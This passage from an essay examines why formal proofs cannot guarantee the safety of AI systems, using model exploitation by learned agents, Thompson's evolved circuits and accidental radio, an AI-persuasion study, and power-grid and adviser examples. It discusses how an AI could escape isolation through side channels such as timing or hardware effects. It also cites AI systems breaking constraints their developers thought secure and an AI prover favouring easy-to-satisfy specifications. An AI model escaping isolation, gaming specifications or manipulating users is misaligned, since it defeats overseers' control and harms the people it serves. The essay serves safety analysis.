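Kieto then retrained the model continuously on the agent's latest real games, and kept the agent's behaviour close to that of the version that had done best in real games. The final agent won 421 of 600 real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the game's built-in opponent never won from there either when it played against itself. The process took about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the agent. That is acceptable for a game, but power grid operators can't cause thousands of blackouts to correct their model of the grid.

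Training in a learned model has also had some success in robotics. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers inside a model that generates video. They started many of the imagined attempts close to points where the robot tended to fail, so the model's errors had less time to build up, and they updated the model as the controller changed. Average success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a real robot got 10% of the way through a bottle-lifting task without training in a learned model, and 25% or 30% with it, depending on which of two models was used.

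Exploiting a model doesn't always ruin the result. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes robot controllers that learned nonsensical actions because the model rewarded them, yet often still worked on the real robot. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on one task, probably because the system planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This fits the formula for how far ahead a system can safely look.

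Another approach is to ask people which of two sequences imagined by a model looks more realistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) focused these questions on situations where the model was least certain. After 1,600 answers, a model of small mazes predicted 97.2% of moves correctly, up from 87.6%. The method suits obvious mistakes, such as an agent passing through a wall, but few people could tell which of two imagined storms had the right inflow.

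These improvements are useful because they make a robot succeed more often. But a guarantee requires a limit on the remaining errors, and a higher success rate doesn't provide one.

### Circuits that used physics their designers had left out

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent searched inside a model and found behaviour that worked only there. Search on a physical device can instead find something that works in reality but is missing from the model.

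*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an early example. Thompson used a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. An evolutionary program generated candidate circuits, loaded each one onto the real chip, measured how well it could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, and bred new candidates from the best. After thousands of generations, a circuit succeeded without a clock, which designers normally use to keep the parts of a digital circuit in step.

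Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts that some cells that looked unnecessary were essential. A few had no wired path to the rest of the working circuit, yet holding them at a constant value changed its performance. They must have affected the other cells through some physical influence that the wiring diagram omits. A proof based on the diagram would have shown that an engineer could safely disable them.

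In a stranger case, reported in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. They got a radio receiver, which picked up a signal from its surroundings instead of generating one (Graham-Rowe 2002, *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*). Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* discusses it as an example of how new sensors can evolve.

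The radio involves both gaps. A circuit that matched its diagram exactly would have had no aerial, so there was a machine-model gap. The result also depended on radio waves in the room, which the designers had not considered, so there was a world-model gap too. For an AI system, the worry is that a computer its developers believe to be isolated could gain a way to receive or send signals. Isolation can also fail for much more ordinary reasons. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, although no proof was involved in that case.

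Unlike most software, both evolutionary programs controlled the connections between components and received measurements from the physical device after every attempt. A program running on a verified kernel can't rewire the processor, but it can choose which memory addresses to read and measure how long operations take, and some known hardware attacks require nothing more. Developers can make such a search harder by withholding accurate clocks and limiting the number of attempts. But in both cases blind variation found effects that the engineers had left out, and an AI system that understands electronics might need far fewer attempts.

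In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, including cases where a system broke a constraint that the developers thought it couldn't break. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens.

### People who are easier to move than the records suggest

A world model that includes people has a further weakness, because an AI system's outputs can change what people believe. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this effect in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. A control group chatted about something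 unrelated to politics instead.

Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control chat. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Then 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching they reached 9.7 points, while the AI systems averaged about 13.9.

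Suppose an engineer had used the human results to build a cautious world model, which assumed that no persuader could move average opinion by more than 10 points in one such conversation. The highest estimate for any individual debater or member of the public was 9.9, within that limit, but the AI systems exceeded it. Records of human persuaders can't provide a safe limit for a system that is more persuasive than all of them.

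In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21p.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The participants were also volunteers in an online study, talking to strangers. Someone who consults the same AI adviser every day might be harder to persuade, or the effects might add up, but a study of single conversations can't show which.

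Developers could first test an adviser on simulated users, but according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, the difference between simulation and reality is largest for simulated users. Language models that play users tend to make AI agents look more capable than they are.

### When deployment changes the facts

In the two-step scheme of Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, the world model consists of facts that hold whether or not anyone installs the computer. An influential AI system can make some of those facts false just by going into service. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* summarises it, a policy based on an estimated model can fail because people adapt to the policy.

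Imagine an AI system that manages a power grid. Its world model comes from years of records in which demand was always low at 2 a.m., so it offers cheap electricity at that hour. If 100,000 households set their cars to charge then, at 7 kilowatts each, they add

100,000 × 7 kW = 700 MW

The records were accurate. They described households that had no reason to wait until 2 a.m.

People who find that an adviser is usually right may also stop checking its answers, so an error they would once have caught now does harm. In a market, competitors may adopt similar systems and all try to sell at once. Adversaries study the system and look for inputs it handles badly, as Parnas expected the Soviet Union to do with missile defence.

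Engineers can respond by modelling how people will react to each thing the system might do, but that requires a much more detailed theory of people than a record of their past behaviour provides. They can also keep retraining the model on new data, as Kieto did, but each update changes the system, and people may adapt again. This process could settle down, or people could keep behaving in new ways that the latest model doesn't cover.

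### Do cheaper proofs shift the balance?

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, argued in 2025 that a proof leaves risk in only two places. The first is side channels, such as the time an operation takes. The second is what he calls the gap between the specification and the world, where the program meets its specification but the specification is wrong. This gap includes both the world-model gap and the intention gap. He therefore treats proofs as one layer of protection among several.

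This is right only if "side channels" is a very broad category. A processor that multiplies two numbers incorrectly isn't leaking information, and neither is a memory chip that loses a bit. Unverified code that the proof relies on can also be wrong. But Dougherty's main point still holds if the category includes every machine-model gap.

Dougherty doesn't want to prove that an AI system is correct, and says it's unclear what that would mean. He considers a 2024 attempt by Gross and colleagues to verify toy neural networks close to a negative result, because the computation required rose almost with the cube of the network's width. Doubling the width would make a proof take nearly eight times as much computation. He would rather see proofs for infrastructure, such as the software people use to log in to remote computers. He also supports gatekeepers for code that AI writes. He accepts that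 a sufficiently powerful AI could probably escape through a side channel, but he is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that powerful. ARIA is making a related bet with its new focus on AI-written proofs.

Nine of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found look like machine-model gaps. If proofs took less work to write, developers could probably eliminate most of those nine by extending the proofs to more of the software. Easier proofs would not have fixed the two bugs in specifications, because a proof shows only that software meets its specification. If the software improves and nothing else does, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from hardware, the surroundings and the specifications.

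Proofs that are easy to produce can also help with the world model. The tank's engineers could prove a safe threshold for every inflow limit from 0.02 to 0.5 cubic metres a second, and switch to a lower threshold when forecasters predict a storm. The proofs would not establish whether the forecast was right or whether the tank had a second pipe.

AI can also help write the specification by translating an ordinary sentence into a formula. Suppose it translates "the level must stay below 5 m" as "no sensor reading may reach 5 m". The sensor can read 2 cm low, so the water could be at 5.01 m while the reading was 4.99 m. A valid proof of the second statement would therefore not guarantee that the water stays below 5 m. If developers reward the AI for completed proofs, it has an incentive to choose specifications that are easy to satisfy, just as a planner favours plans for which the world model's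 predictions are wrong. A person should at least read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

Dougherty thinks specifications can capture what people want from some programs, particularly those that simply turn an input into an output. He expects specifications of human values to fail when a powerful system optimises against them. He calls proofs that cover effects in the world "far future space age scifi tech".

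### Three claims and what they assume

How much a capable AI system worsens each gap depends on the claim to be proved. The table compares a claim about a kernel with two claims about effects.

| Claim | What must be true of the computer | What must be true of the surroundings | What a capable AI system could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel keeps two processes apart | The processor, the memory and any unverified low-level code match the machine model | Nobody tampers with the hardware | Physical effects missing from the machine model |
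| An AI-run power grid stays within its limits | The control computers work | The models of equipment, weather, demand and attackers are right, including how customers respond to prices | Plans that are safe only in the model |
| An AI adviser does not manipulate its users | The computers that run and check the adviser work | Somebody knows how messages change beliefs, and which changes count as manipulation | Forms of influence missing from the model of people |

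A proof about a kernel can cover anything both processes do with the processor's instructions. A cleverer program can then break the proven guarantee only through something the model leaves out, such as memory disturbance or timing. In this case, a capable AI system mainly makes the gap between the machine and its model matter more.

The grid needs more assumptions, but many of them concern equipment that engineers understand well. Engineers can also make the claim easier to prove by letting the system disconnect customers whenever a line is close to its limit. The equipment would then be safe even if the demand forecast was badly wrong. But the system could meet that specification by cutting off a hospital, which the people who wrote it would not want. To guarantee that customers keep their power as well, the proof would need a limit on demand that still holds after customers have adapted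 to the system.

For the adviser, faults in the computer matter little, because a perfect computer would still deliver a manipulative message. There is no agreed theory of which messages manipulate people. Evidence is mixed even on personalisation, one suspected technique. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made little difference.

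The developers could instead prove something about the adviser's outputs. A rule against false statements would be valuable, but it wouldn't limit persuasion much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

Limiting the length and speed of messages looks more promising. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A gatekeeper could easily enforce such a limit, and engineers could prove that it does. But they would still rely on an experiment for the claim that short, slow messages persuade less, and a system trained to persuade within the limit might do better than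 the ones in the study. The coached debaters also moved people by nearly 10 points, so an AI held to their level could still be persuasive.
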